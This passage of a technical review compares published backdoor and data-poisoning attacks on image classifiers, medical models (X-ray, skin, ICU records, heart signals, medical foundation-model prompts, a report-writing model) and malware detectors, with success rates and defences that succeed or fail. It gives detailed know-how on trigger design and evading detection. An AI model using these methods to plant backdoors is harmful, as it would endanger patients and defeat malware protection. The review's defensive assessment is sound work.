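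The 30.8% for random pictures is higher than Turner and colleagues' results would suggest, and it rose to 78.3% when 20% of the class was altered. The two teams used different models, and the *Wicked Oddities* tests covered only one CIFAR-10 class, airplanes, which may be an easy target. The same attack's success can vary widely with the class and the model.

The attack was much weaker on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs with many classes of unequal size. With 5% of the target class altered, or 0.19% of the whole set, the BadNets trigger succeeded 5.7% of the time when the pictures to alter were chosen at random and 10.4% with the best selection method. The wave pattern succeeded 47.6% and 54.9% of the time. One possible reason is that models classify these signs correctly about 99% of the time, so few images are hard enough to produce large errors. Traffic signs also differ from the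 photographs used to train the public image model, which may make it worse at finding the hard ones. A success rate measured on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over even to another set of small photographs.

### Changing only the labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels, even with a trigger that appears in none of the training images.

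They first trained a model with an ordinary dirty-label attack and recorded how its weights changed. They then searched for false labels that would change a model's weights in a similar way when it trained on unaltered images. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for one standard model.

| Labels changed | Share of the whole set | Wave pattern | Patches in the corners | Three altered pixels |
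|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |

With 1,000 labels changed, clean accuracy fell from about 92.5% to between 90.0% and 90.8%. A developer with no unaltered model for comparison could easily overlook this drop. The attack's success also varied by model design. With the same number of changed labels, the wave pattern succeeded 81.2% of the time on a second standard design and 48.0% on a third.

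The pull formula partly explains this if t measures how much a picture happens to resemble the trigger. A thousand mislabelled pictures with t = 0.1 pull as hard as 100 that contain the whole trigger. Unaltered pictures with a similar resemblance and correct labels counteract this pull as w grows, which may be why the attack needs so many changes. The three-pixel trigger probably did badly because ordinary pictures resemble it too weakly. Resemblance is not the full explanation, because the attack was weaker when Jha and colleagues simply relabelled the pictures most similar to the trigger than when they used their search.

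The researchers also studied labels that come from another model. When a second model learned from a backdoored model's answers on unaltered pictures, an ordinary backdoor did not transfer, and the attack success rate was 0.2%. The backdoor did transfer when the researchers designed the false answers for this purpose. This matters for datasets in which software drafts the labels, as it does for some of the cancer scans described earlier.

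*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used a simpler approach, in which the trigger is a feature that some pictures already have. The paper's example is cloudy weather. If every cloudy photograph is labelled "bird", a model may learn that clouds mean "bird". In the experiments, the trigger was a particular pattern of brightness in one corner, and the researchers assigned the target class to the 5% of training pictures that had it.

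The researchers measured the attack success rate separately for pictures that naturally had the feature and pictures slightly edited to include it. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 89.9% and 48.2% respectively with one model, and 62.7% and 39.1% with another. On handwritten digits, they were 61.1% and 76.6%. Without an attack, both would be about 10%. When the researchers changed only 2% of the labels, most of the edited pictures no longer triggered the attack, but those that naturally had the feature often still did. Clean accuracy fell slightly as the share of false labels rose. The researchers warn that more elaborate data augmentation could disrupt the attack.

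Both label-only methods leave many false labels for a reviewer to find. With 5% of labels false, a random sample of 100 images would contain about five false labels, compared with about one in the X-ray example. However, the mislabelled images came from all the other classes, so the errors could look like careless labelling, and expert labels contain genuine mistakes too.

### When the model chooses what people label

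Some projects save specialists' time with active learning, in which a model picks the items for people to label next, usually those it is least certain about. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this by altering images to contain a trigger and make the model uncertain. The images then reach the annotators, who label them correctly.

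In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker altered 0.5% of a pool of unlabelled pictures, and annotators could label 10% of the pool. Under a tenth of the altered pictures reached the annotators when pictures were selected at random, compared with 89.4% when they were selected by a standard measure of uncertainty. In a pool of 10,000 pictures, about 45 of the 50 altered ones would then be among the 1,000 labelled, raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% in the pool to about 4.5% in the newly labelled data.

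When the wave pattern was the trigger, the attack success rate rose from 16.4% with random selection to 43.7%. The highest success rate in any of the paper's settings was 94%. Clean accuracy did not change significantly.

The attacker in these tests had a full copy of the model that selected the pictures. When Zhi and colleagues gave the attacker a different model, both the selection rate and the attack success rate fell to about the level of random selection. The pool was also unusually favourable to an attack. It contained only distorted pictures that the model had misclassified, so almost any of them would produce a large error.

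This attack happens before labelling, so it isn't post-labelling tampering. A cryptographic hash recorded when the annotator finished would match the altered file perfectly.

Zhi and colleagues also retested two older clean-label methods in 2025. The wave pattern, from 2019, worked again, succeeding more than half the time for over half of the CIFAR-10 classes with 1% of the pool altered. Turner and colleagues' method mostly failed, with success rates below 30% for more than half of the classes. Zhi and colleagues think the wave pattern is easier for a model to learn. Their result narrows Turner and colleagues' 2019 finding but doesn't overturn it, because they added a few altered pictures to a model that was already trained, while Turner and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The comparison didn't include Narcissus or either of the label-only attacks.

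### What small pictures leave open

Anyone can tell whether a slightly distorted bird in CIFAR-10 is still a bird. Turner and colleagues inspected their altered images themselves and found the labels believable. In a chest X-ray, the same kind of distortion could hide a faint shadow or create one, and only a radiologist could judge whether the label was still correct. An attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show whether it would remain clean-label on chest X-rays.

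Image size also matters. The original BadNets pattern covers nine pixels, which is almost 1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only about one part in 760,000 of the median VinDr-CXR image. The pattern would nearly vanish when the developer shrank the image for training. The attacker would need a mark designed to survive shrinking or a larger one, which is easier to see at full size.

Medical datasets are also often unbalanced, with far more healthy images than images of a given disease, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class. Only the traffic-sign dataset in these experiments was clearly unbalanced, and clean-label attacks were weakest on it. Medical datasets could still be more vulnerable than traffic signs, because they contain many borderline cases on which even specialists disagree. If those cases are also hard for a model to classify, it would rely heavily on a trigger added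 to them. A hospital with little time for rechecking might therefore do better to recheck borderline images first than to sample at random.

A malware training example may be only a row of numbers, so "correct to a human reader" means much less. An attacker who plans to use the backdoor also needs a trigger that can be added to a program without breaking it. The argument about prediction errors still applies, since it doesn't depend on the kind of data. It suggests that EMBER2024's builders may have made clean-label poisoning a little harder by discarding the files on which antivirus engines disagreed, if those files are also the ones a model would find hard to classify.

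## Experiments on medical datasets

Researchers have planted backdoors in models trained on X-rays, skin images, CT scans, heart recordings and intensive-care records, and most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. However, the attacks relied on false labels, which a second specialist could notice. Many also altered a much larger share of the data than the CIFAR-10 attacks required, or controlled part of the training, which someone who can only edit a stored dataset can't do.

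### A few black pixels on a chest X-ray

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, studied an attacker who can change the training set but takes no part in the training. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each image has 14 labels, one per disease, because a patient can have several diseases at once. The trigger was a black square one to four pixels wide. On the altered images, the researchers marked the target disease as present and the other 13 as absent, so that the trigger would make the model report only the target disease, whatever diseases the patient had.

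They altered 40% of the training images, more than 250 times the share that Turner and colleagues needed for a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10.

In these experiments, the attack success rate is the share of triggered images without the target disease for which the model gives that disease a probability of at least 0.6, or at least 0.9 in a stricter version. The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a disease that is present than to one that is absent. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

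| | Control, clean data | 1 pixel wide | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, threshold 0.6 | 57.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Attack success rate, threshold 0.9 | 26.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| AUROC, ordinary images | 0.846 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.850 |
| AUROC, triggered images against their true labels | 0.848 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.704 | 0.727 |

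Every figure, including the seemingly perfect single-pixel results, is the highest value the measure reached at any point in training. In the bottom row, a high value is bad for the attacker because it suggests that at some point the model with the one-pixel backdoor diagnosed triggered images as accurately as ordinary ones, so the trigger was hardly working. The lowest success rates rose sharply only when the square was three pixels wide. The paper doesn't report the success rate for the version of the model a developer would keep, which is usually the one that does best on ordinary images.

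Taking the highest value probably also explains the odd 57.4% in the control column, because it selects the moment when a model most overpredicts the target disease. The stricter threshold gives a clearer comparison, 26.8% against almost 100%.

The trigger did not need a fixed position. When the researchers placed a square at random, the success rate at the lower threshold stayed between 96.3% and 99.4%. They also mixed triggered images into a test set to see when overall performance would drop. AUROC peaked at 0.852 with one triggered image in 1,000 and at 0.761 with one in ten. A hospital that monitors only a model's average performance would therefore miss an attacker who uses the trigger rarely.

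The poisoning rate makes the attack much easier to find in the dataset. If a radiologist reread ten randomly chosen training images, the chance that none was altered would be about 0.6%. Rereading images may even be unnecessary, because at least 40% of the labels would name the same disease, which a simple count would reveal.

Nwadike and colleagues tried checking the model's answers with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. In their example, it highlighted the lungs in the ordinary image and the breastbone, where the trigger was, in the altered one. A map from a middle layer of the network located the trigger more precisely, especially early in training.

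A radiologist who saw such a map might well distrust the diagnosis. But the map looks suspicious only when the image contains the trigger, so a hospital can't rely on it to show that a model is safe before using the model. Nwadike and colleagues also didn't test a trigger placed where a doctor would expect to see disease, and a coloured patch there would look normal on the map.

### Hiding the trigger in an image's frequencies

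*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021; published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2022) spreads its trigger across the whole image using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Long waves make up broad shading, and short ones make up fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Edges depend mostly on the phases, so changing the amplitudes alters an image's shading and contrast but leaves the outlines of organs in place.

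FIBA mixes some of the low-frequency amplitudes of an unrelated photograph into those of the medical image, while keeping all of the medical image's phases. This faintly changes the whole image but leaves the anatomy in place.

How a trigger alters an image matters most for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, for example as kidney or tumour. A square patch covers some of those pixels, and a trigger that bends the image moves pixels away from their labels. Feng and colleagues tested whether their method would do better on segmentation, ordinary classification and detection, in which a model draws boxes around objects.

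| | Skin lesions (classification) | Kidney CT (segmentation) | Endoscopy video (detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of dataset | 25,331 images | 210 patients | 2,147 frames |
| False answer | Actinic keratosis, a skin condition | Tumour pixels called kidney | Image artefacts called instruments |
| Poisoning rate | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Success, FIBA | 99.5% | 71.4% | 16.6% |
| Success, white square | 99.9% | 59.0% | 10.5% |
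| Success, faint overlaid picture | 99.9% | 67.6% | 16.3% |
| Success, bent image | 99.4% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Clean performance, unaltered data | 86.2% accuracy | 56.2% tumour overlap | 19.4 precision score |
| Clean performance, FIBA | 85.4% accuracy | 54.5% tumour overlap | 19.5 precision score |

On skin images, the frequency method was no more successful than a white-square trigger. Its advantage is that people and some detection methods are less likely to detect it. The success rate stayed above 99% whichever of the eight skin conditions was the target class, whereas the success rates of the clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 varied widely between classes.

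The kidney result is more worrying because FIBA's trigger reduced the overlap between predicted and true tumour outlines from 54.5% to 21.0%, with much of the tumour labelled as the surrounding organ. But FIBA's lead over the faint overlaid picture is only 3.8 points, less than the standard deviation of either result across the three test runs. The white square's results varied even more, and only the bent image was clearly worse than FIBA.

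The attack mostly failed on the detection task. The trigger left about five in six artefact boxes unaffected, and the detector was poor at finding artefacts even without an attack. The paper presents all three datasets as evidence that FIBA works, which overstates the result on this one.

The attack also altered more data than the poisoning rates suggest. At first, mixing other photographs into skin images activated the backdoor 83% of the time, so the model had learned to react to unusual shading rather than to one secret pattern. The researchers reduced this to 7% by training on decoys, which were images altered with other photographs but labelled correctly. They used as many decoys as falsely labelled images, which doubled the altered share to 20% for skin images, 40% for endoscopy and 60% for kidney scans.

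Feng and colleagues mixed the decoys into each training batch, which a data engineer couldn't do. The engineer could instead put decoys in the stored dataset, or leave them out, since the skin attack was just as successful without them. Images from a scanner with unusual shading might accidentally activate a backdoor trained without decoys, though Feng and colleagues didn't test this.

Grad-CAM highlighted the location of the other triggers but did not expose FIBA. FIBA's trigger changes the whole image, so there was no specific location to highlight, and the maps resembled those of an unaltered model. The check that Nwadike and colleagues recommend therefore works for small patches but makes a backdoored model look clean when the trigger changes the whole image.

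### Missing values and heart signals

An intensive-care record is a table with many empty cells, because staff can't measure everything every hour. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used the pattern of empty cells as a backdoor trigger in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*.

The experiments used MIMIC-III, a public set of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, and models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Each model takes 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, for each of the first 48 hours of intensive care, which makes a table of 816 cells. On average, 57% of the cells are empty. A program fills each gap with the last known value or a standard one. It also keeps a second table, called a mask, that records which cells staff measured. Models are often trained on the mask too because it improves their predictions.

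The attacker chooses one mask and makes certain records match it by deleting some values and filling in others. To make the mask look natural, Joe and colleagues generated it with a neural network that had learned what ordinary masks look like. They then switched the labels of the altered records between survival and death.

With the simplest of their four models, altering 0.4% of the training set gave an attack success rate of 98%. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers, which added small errors to the measured values, had to alter 3% to reach the same rate. The difference is consistent with the earlier argument about rare triggers, because a fixed pattern across 816 cells is unlikely to appear by chance in ordinary records.

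A poisoning rate of 2% barely changed performance on ordinary records. When the attack relabelled deaths as survivors, however, a rate of 5% made the models noticeably worse at recognising ordinary deaths, which could alert a developer. Deaths made up only 13.5% of the training set, so relabelling 5% of all records this way removed more than a third of the deaths.

Joe and colleagues also tried to restrict the backdoor to patients who weighed over 80 kg. It also affected lighter patients until the researchers added decoys, which were records of lighter patients with the trigger and the correct label. The decoys made the attack more selective but weakened it for two of the four models when the aim was to hide deaths.

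This attack needs few altered records and no control over training, so it is well suited to a finished dataset. The false labels are also harder to catch by sampling. A random check of 100 records would miss all the altered ones about two-thirds of the time. However, the labels record whether patients died, which is a fact in the hospital's files rather than a specialist's opinion. The hospital could therefore check every label by computer, but users of the anonymised public version can't.

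Using the backdoor would be harder than planting it, because an attacker would have to fill in and delete cells across two days of a real patient's record before the model processed it. The attack may also fail if the developer trains the model without the mask.

The heart-signal experiment by Chang and colleagues needed a higher poisoning rate. They used 8,528 recordings from a public competition and one of its winning models, a neural network that sorts heart rhythms into four groups. The trigger was a short wave added to the signal, and the target class was atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. With a wave covering 2% of the recording, the attack success rate was 97.7% when they altered 5% of the training set and 0% when they altered 1%. Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.1% in the successful attack.

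A rate of exactly 0% is strange, because a model with 85% accuracy should sometimes mistake another rhythm for atrial fibrillation. The gap between the two results is still too large to ignore. An intruder who broke into the storage and could alter only 1% of these recordings would probably have failed with this trigger. The paper implies but doesn't state that the altered recordings got the target label. If they did, a cardiologist who reread them could probably spot a normal rhythm labelled as atrial fibrillation.

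Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with joint training across 100 simulated institutions. When half of the institutions altered 10% of their recordings, the attack succeeded 17% of the time. If all the institutions held the same number of recordings, about 5% of the total were altered, the same share that gave a 97.7% success rate without joint training. Joint training may have diluted the backdoor, but the jointly trained model was much less accurate, at 70% even without an attack, so it may have learned everything less well. The highest success rate, 71%, came when half of the institutions altered 40% of their recordings.

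They also attacked mortality prediction on MIMIC-III by slightly changing measurements that naturally vary, such as blood pressure, while leaving fixed facts, such as sex, unchanged. When they altered 1% of the training set, a simple model gave the attacker's answer 94% of the time. This supports Joe and colleagues' finding that models trained on patient tables can be easy to backdoor. In a separate test without a trigger, five of six mortality models stayed almost as accurate when 10% of the records had wrong labels, so a good test score is weak evidence that nobody has changed the labels.

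### Attacks on medical foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that one organisation trains on broad data and others adapt to their own tasks. Many medical foundation models learn from images paired with text. To classify an image, the model turns it into a list of numbers, does the same with a phrase for each possible diagnosis, and picks the phrase whose numbers are most similar to the image's. In prompt learning, a developer adapts the model by replacing part of each phrase with numbers tuned on a few labelled images, leaving the model itself unchanged.

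Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues showed in *BAPLe* (2024) that an attacker can put a backdoor in this small prompt. They tuned the prompt and a faint noise pattern together so that an image with the noise and a small visible patch would be closest to the phrase for the target class. They tested four foundation models on three sets of chest X-rays and three of tissue images, with 32 training images per class. The attack's success rate ranged from 90.4% to 100%.

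Clean accuracy was usually higher than with an unaltered prompt or at most two percentage points lower. In one chest X-ray test, however, it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%. Hanif and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 5%, but their example of 8 altered images out of 288 is 2.8%. On that tissue dataset, with one of the models, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1% and 95.2% of the time at 3%.

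BAPLe's attacker has much more power than someone who tampers with a stored dataset. Hanif and colleagues imagine a hospital that sends a few labelled images to a dishonest company and gets back a finished prompt. The company controls the entire adaptation and can use the model to design the trigger. The hospital's images and labels remain unchanged, so neither a second reading nor a cryptographic hash would reveal the backdoor.

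Some of the paper's comparison tests are more relevant to dataset tampering. The researchers used a fixed patch and tuned only the prompt on the altered images, much as a developer who unknowingly used a tampered dataset would. The patch succeeded at least 94% of the time on all three X-ray sets with BioMedCLIP, a model trained on a broad range of medical images, but only 28% to 51% of the time with MedCLIP, which specialises in chest X-rays. Access to the dataset can therefore be enough to plant a backdoor, but how often it works depends heavily on the model.

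FIBA also did much worse in these tests than on Feng and colleagues' skin images. On the nine-class tissue set, it scored 17.4% with one model when Hanif and colleagues tuned only the prompt. A model that ignored the trigger would have scored 11.1%, because they used each class as the target in turn and counted images already in the target class. When they retrained a whole model with FIBA, accuracy on another tissue set fell from 84.5% to 58.1%, a loss that a developer would notice.

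In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the BAPLe attack with success rates of 82% to 100%. They also tested whether the backdoor would work in a different model by transferring the prompt and noise without retuning them. Backdoors made for MedCLIP had success rates less than 10 percentage points lower on BioMedCLIP, but those made for BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. When they moved backdoors between the two tissue models, the results depended on the dataset. On one dataset, the backdoor remained nearly as effective, but accuracy on ordinary images fell substantially, so a hospital that tested the borrowed prompt might reject it.

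Because of this transfer, the attacker could also post an infected prompt online for others to download. This still isn't tampering with specialist-labelled data, because the attacker distributes the trained prompt and doesn't need access to the hospital's dataset.

Khan and colleagues also tried to repair infected prompts. In their method, the user trains a new prompt on a small set of trusted images while pushing it away from the suspect one. The attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 5.1% in the best case, but only from 95.5% to 66.6% in the worst. The worst result, which left two-thirds of triggered images misclassified, hardly counts as a repair, but none of the methods they compared was reliable across all the models and datasets. Accuracy on ordinary images rose in nine of the twelve tests and fell by no more than six percentage points in the other three.

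They also found that triggered images didn't form one separate group in the model's internal measurements. This may be a problem for detection methods that look for such groups. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, combines one such method with another.

Other models write a description of an image instead of choosing a label. The attack in *BadToken* (2025) made such a model add a harmful drug recommendation to its description of a chest X-ray. It worked on 49 of 50 test images (98%), and the recommendation also appeared in the description of one image without the trigger. The attacker's dataset consisted of 2,000 X-rays with diagnoses written by GPT-4, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone altered reports written by radiologists. Because there were only 50 test images, the true success rate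 could also be several percentage points lower.

### Do triggers survive normal image processing?

Hospitals reconstruct, compress and resize images before a model processes them, and any of these steps could damage a trigger. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body from many angles, and software turns the measurements into pictures. In the most direct test, *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues put a trigger in the CT measurements and ran a standard reconstruction program on them.

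The trigger still worked on 98.4% of the reconstructed lung scans. Accuracy on scans without the trigger was 99.2%, compared with 99.8% for an unaltered model. A white square added to the measurements worked almost as often but visibly damaged the images. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original, images with the square scored 0.62 and those with the new trigger scored 0.98.

Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who needs access only to the scanner or to data in transit, but their experiment gave the attacker more access than that. It trained a diagnostic model, used that model to design the trigger, and then trained the same model on altered scans to give the target answer. They also split individual images at random between training and testing, although the images came from only 160 people. Images from the same person probably ended up in both sets, which would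 inflate the accuracy figures. They do not report a poisoning rate.

Like the attack on active learning, this one happens before labelling, so a hash taken after labelling would match the altered scans. It counts as tampering after labelling only if the attacker also changes the labels later.

Khan and colleagues tested blurring and heavy JPEG compression as defences against BAPLe, and their results also give a rough idea of how ordinary image processing might affect the attack. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, BAPLe's success rate fell from about 96% to 72% after blurring and 66% after compression, with individual results after compression ranging from 45% to 88%. An attacker who expected compression could probably design a trigger that survives it better, so these figures may understate the risk.

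*Poisoned Lung* (2026), an executive master's thesis at Aalborg University, compared a small patch, a slight bending of the image and a frequency trigger on chest X-rays. It also tested a defence that processes images before they reach the model, which stopped some attacks but not others. Nwadike and colleagues don't say whether they added their black squares before or after resizing the X-rays. If they added them afterwards, a single black pixel placed in the original file might disappear during resizing.

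None of these teams trained a model on altered data from one hospital and then tested the trigger at another. Joe and colleagues' records came from a single hospital. Feng and colleagues' endoscopy frames came from six medical centres, but they don't report results for each centre separately. A trigger that works reliably in these experiments could therefore still fail on another hospital's scanners and software. An attacker who works at the hospital where the model will run faces less of this risk, because the training images and the patient's scan may go through the same system.

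### How closely the attackers match

The table compares the main experiments. The poisoning rates refer to the whole training set and exclude decoys.

| Experiment | Data and model | What the attacker controlled | Labels changed? | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean performance, attacked and unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues, 3-pixel square | Chest X-rays; DenseNet-121 | Training data | Yes | 40% | 99.9% | AUROC 0.851 and 0.846 |
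| Feng and colleagues | Skin images; ResNet-50 | Training data and batches | Yes | 10% | 99.5% | 85.4% and 86.2% |
| Joe and colleagues | Intensive-care records; simplest of four models | Training data | Yes | 0.4% | 98% | Nearly identical |
| Chang and colleagues | Heart recordings; 13-layer network | Part of the training data | Implied | 5% | 97.7% | 83.1% and 85.1% |
| Hanif and colleagues | X-rays and tissue; four foundation models | The whole adaptation | Yes | 5% stated, 2.8% in the example | 90.4% to 100% | From 11 points lower to 4 higher |
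| Yang and colleagues | Lung CT; VGG | Scanner data and training | Implied | Not given | 98.4% | 99.2% and 99.8% |

Joe and colleagues provide the best evidence about tampering with a finished dataset, because their attacker changed few records and did not interfere with training. Chang and colleagues' intruder also fits this scenario well. Nwadike and colleagues gave their attacker the right kind of access but let them alter an implausibly large share of the images. Feng and colleagues' method could work from stored files, but they didn't test a lower poisoning rate.

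The image experiments rely on false labels, which limits what we can conclude from them about a careful attacker. A specialist who reread 100 of Feng and colleagues' skin images would probably find about ten with changed labels. Clean-label poisoning would avoid this. *Checkerboard* (2026) makes such an attack look more practical, because it uses a fixed mathematical pattern and doesn't require the attacker to train a model first. But it is a general image attack, so its results may not hold for medical scans. A useful medical test would alter a few hundred borderline X-rays, leave every label unchanged, and ask radiologists whether the labels were still correct.

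## Experiments on malware datasets

Most of the medical experiments depended on false labels. Researchers who attack malware detectors usually assume that the attacker can't change labels, because antivirus engines assign them after the attacker submits the file. The attacker can only add a trigger to harmless files, let the engines correctly label them harmless, and hope that a model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software.

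### Uploading harmless files that carry a trigger

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020; published at USENIX Security 2021) describes this attack in detail. A security company may need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a detector, so it gets most of them from shared services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file, and adds a small set that its own staff have checked.

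The attacker gives many harmless programs the same unusual combination of file properties, which is the trigger, and uploads them. A company later trains its detector on these files. When the attacker releases a malicious program with the same properties, the backdoored detector classifies it as harmless.

The detector sees each file as a row of numbers, called features, so the attacker must decide which features to set and what values to give them. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction for one file into a contribution from each feature:

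score = baseline + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ

A positive contribution pushes the model towards "malware" and a negative one towards "harmless". If the baseline is 0 and three features contribute +2.0, −0.5 and +0.1, the score is 1.6, which converts to an 83% probability of malware. Summing a feature's contributions over many files shows how heavily the model relies on it and which label it favours.

The researchers used these totals to design two kinds of trigger. For a stand-out trigger, they chose influential features and gave them values that were rare or gave the model little information, so that few existing files would contradict the hidden rule. For a blended trigger, they built a combination of values that already occurred together in harmless files. Blended triggers resemble the Narcissus attack on images, which also used a pattern the model already associated with the target class.

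### When the attacker can set any feature

The main experiments used the first version of EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. The first version has 600,000 labelled training files, half of them malicious, and describes each file with 2,351 features. The main target was LightGBM, a detector that combines many decision trees. The table shows attack success rates for one type of stand-out trigger, measured only on malware that the detector caught before the attack.

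| Harmless files altered | Share of the whole set | 4-feature trigger | 8-feature trigger | 16-feature trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.25% | 34.1% | 69.1% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.5% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 99.0% |
| 6,000 | 1% | 59.7% | 97.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 12,000 | 2% | 79.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With 1% of the training set altered (2% of the harmless class) and an eight-feature trigger, the detector recognised less than 3% of the triggered malware it had previously caught. Its accuracy on clean data changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and false alarms barely increased.

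A neural network was harder to attack and needed a larger trigger. With 1% of the set altered, a blended trigger succeeded about 95% of the time with 32 features and 99% with 128. Altering more files didn't always raise the success rate. With a 16-feature stand-out trigger, it fell from 79% to 46% as the number of altered files rose from 3,000 to 12,000.

The attacker didn't need a copy of the company's model. A 16-feature trigger designed using the neural network reduced the tree-based detector's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82 percentage points. In another test, an attacker with a fifth of the training data did nearly as well as one with all of it.

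These success rates come from changing numbers in a table. Someone who uploads files must produce real programs with those numbers, which is much harder.

### Keeping the program working

An attacker can add a square to an X-ray in almost any position or colour and still have a valid image, but changing a few bytes of a program can stop it from running. A broken harmless file may look suspicious, and broken malware is useless to its author.

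The features also limit what an attacker can do. Of EMBER's 2,351 features, 2,316 come from hashing, which here means converting long lists of items, such as the text strings in a file, into a fixed number of counts. Working out what change to a program would produce a chosen count is very difficult. An attacker could edit the other 35 features directly, but some of them depend on each other. For example, Windows programs are made up of blocks called sections, and adding a writable section also raises the total number of sections. Severi and colleagues ended up with 17 features that they could set independently.

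Some changes also work in only one direction. An attacker can easily make a file larger, but may break it by making it smaller.

With only these 17 features and 1% of the set altered, stand-out triggers succeeded 41% to 44% of the time against the tree-based detector, and blended triggers succeeded 17% of the time. The often much higher figures in the table above therefore don't apply to an attacker who has to upload working programs. In another test with the 17 features, a stand-out trigger succeeded 55% of the time, even though the attacker could only send files to the model and see its outputs.

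The researchers then tried to add the triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs, and ran the programs in an isolated test environment. With the trigger designed for the tree-based detector, their editing tool worked on 75 of the harmless programs, all of which still behaved harmlessly. Only 47 of the malicious programs still behaved maliciously, compared with 93 before the changes. When the editing failed, it was usually because the program was already larger than the trigger required. Criminals who write their own malware would have less trouble with this, because they can design it to fit the trigger.

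Other file types had different restrictions. For PDFs, Severi and colleagues used 10,000 files described by 135 features, of which they could reliably edit 30. The attack succeeded 79% of the time with 1.5% of the training set altered, but results varied widely when they altered less. For Android apps, they only added entries to the list of permissions and hardware that an app requests, because removing entries could break the app. That attack succeeded 57% of the time with 2% of the training set altered.

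Malware triggers have an advantage over image triggers because they don't have to look normal to a person. One of Severi and colleagues' example triggers set the required Windows version to a five-digit number, although real version numbers have one or two digits. Usually nobody opens the file, though an analyst who did could easily notice the number.

### Filtering the training data

Severi and colleagues also tested three ways to find and remove altered files before training. They applied all three to only the 32 most important features, assuming the defender knew the attacker would target influential ones. The most successful was isolation forest, which looks for records that are unusually easy to separate from the rest. The table shows its results against attackers who could edit 17 features and had altered 6,000 files.

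| Detector and trigger | Attack success before filtering | Altered files removed | Unaltered harmless files removed | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, stand-out (rare values) | 41% | 6,000 | 11,184 | 1% |
| Trees, stand-out (uninformative values) | 44% | 6,000 | 11,480 | 1% |
| Trees, blended | 17% | 204 | 8,927 | 16% |
| Neural network, stand-out (rare values) | 59% | 6,000 | 14,512 | 0% |
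| Neural network, blended | 15% | 175 | 13,289 | 20% |

The filter removed every file with a stand-out trigger, along with 4% to 5% of the harmless class, but it missed almost all the files with blended triggers. In these tests, the attacker had to choose between a trigger that worked fairly well but was easy to remove and one that was hard to find but usually failed. Detection also depended on which features the researchers used. When they ran isolation forest on all 2,351 features, it found only about 1% of the altered files.

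The other two filters did much worse. Spectral signatures discarded the 15% of harmless files that stood out most along the main direction in which the data varied. It removed at most 962 of the 6,000 altered files, while discarding 15% at random would have removed about 900. The other filter, a clustering method, removed up to 3,825 altered files but also removed between 93,000 and 138,000 harmless ones, nearly a third to almost half of the class.

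### Hiding a single file

Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, aimed to hide one particular malicious file. Their trigger consisted of extra sections that don't affect how a program runs. They added these to the malicious file and to the harmless files most similar to it.

They repeated the attack for 23,400 malicious files in a later version of EMBER. To reduce detection to zero, they had to alter 8.7% of the training set on average for the tree-based detector and 7.5% for a neural network. The training set had 600,000 files, so 8.7% is about 52,000, or more than a sixth of the harmless class. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than one percentage point. They also tried the attack on several real copies of the WannaCry ransomware, which the detector missed after they altered 8% of the training data.

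Shapira and colleagues estimate that complete success against a real company could take a few million files, which would be a huge number to upload. They suggest that the attacker could upload them through a network of hijacked computers, or hide the trigger in a popular open-source library so that other developers' harmless programs would carry it. They didn't test either method in practice.

The paper describes the backdoor as targeting a single file, but the experiments don't establish this. The researchers checked that the model still recognised malware without the trigger, which is true of any successful backdoor, but they didn't show that it would still recognise other malware with the trigger. The attack may be selective only because the attacker puts the trigger in one file.

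The experiments show convincingly that one simple check fails against some attacks. A defender can keep 20 known files from each malware family (a group of closely related malicious programs) and retest them whenever the model is retrained. This check detected about 99% of attacks designed to hide a whole family, which lower the model's accuracy on that family even without a trigger. At the same threshold, it caught almost none of the attacks that hid a single file.

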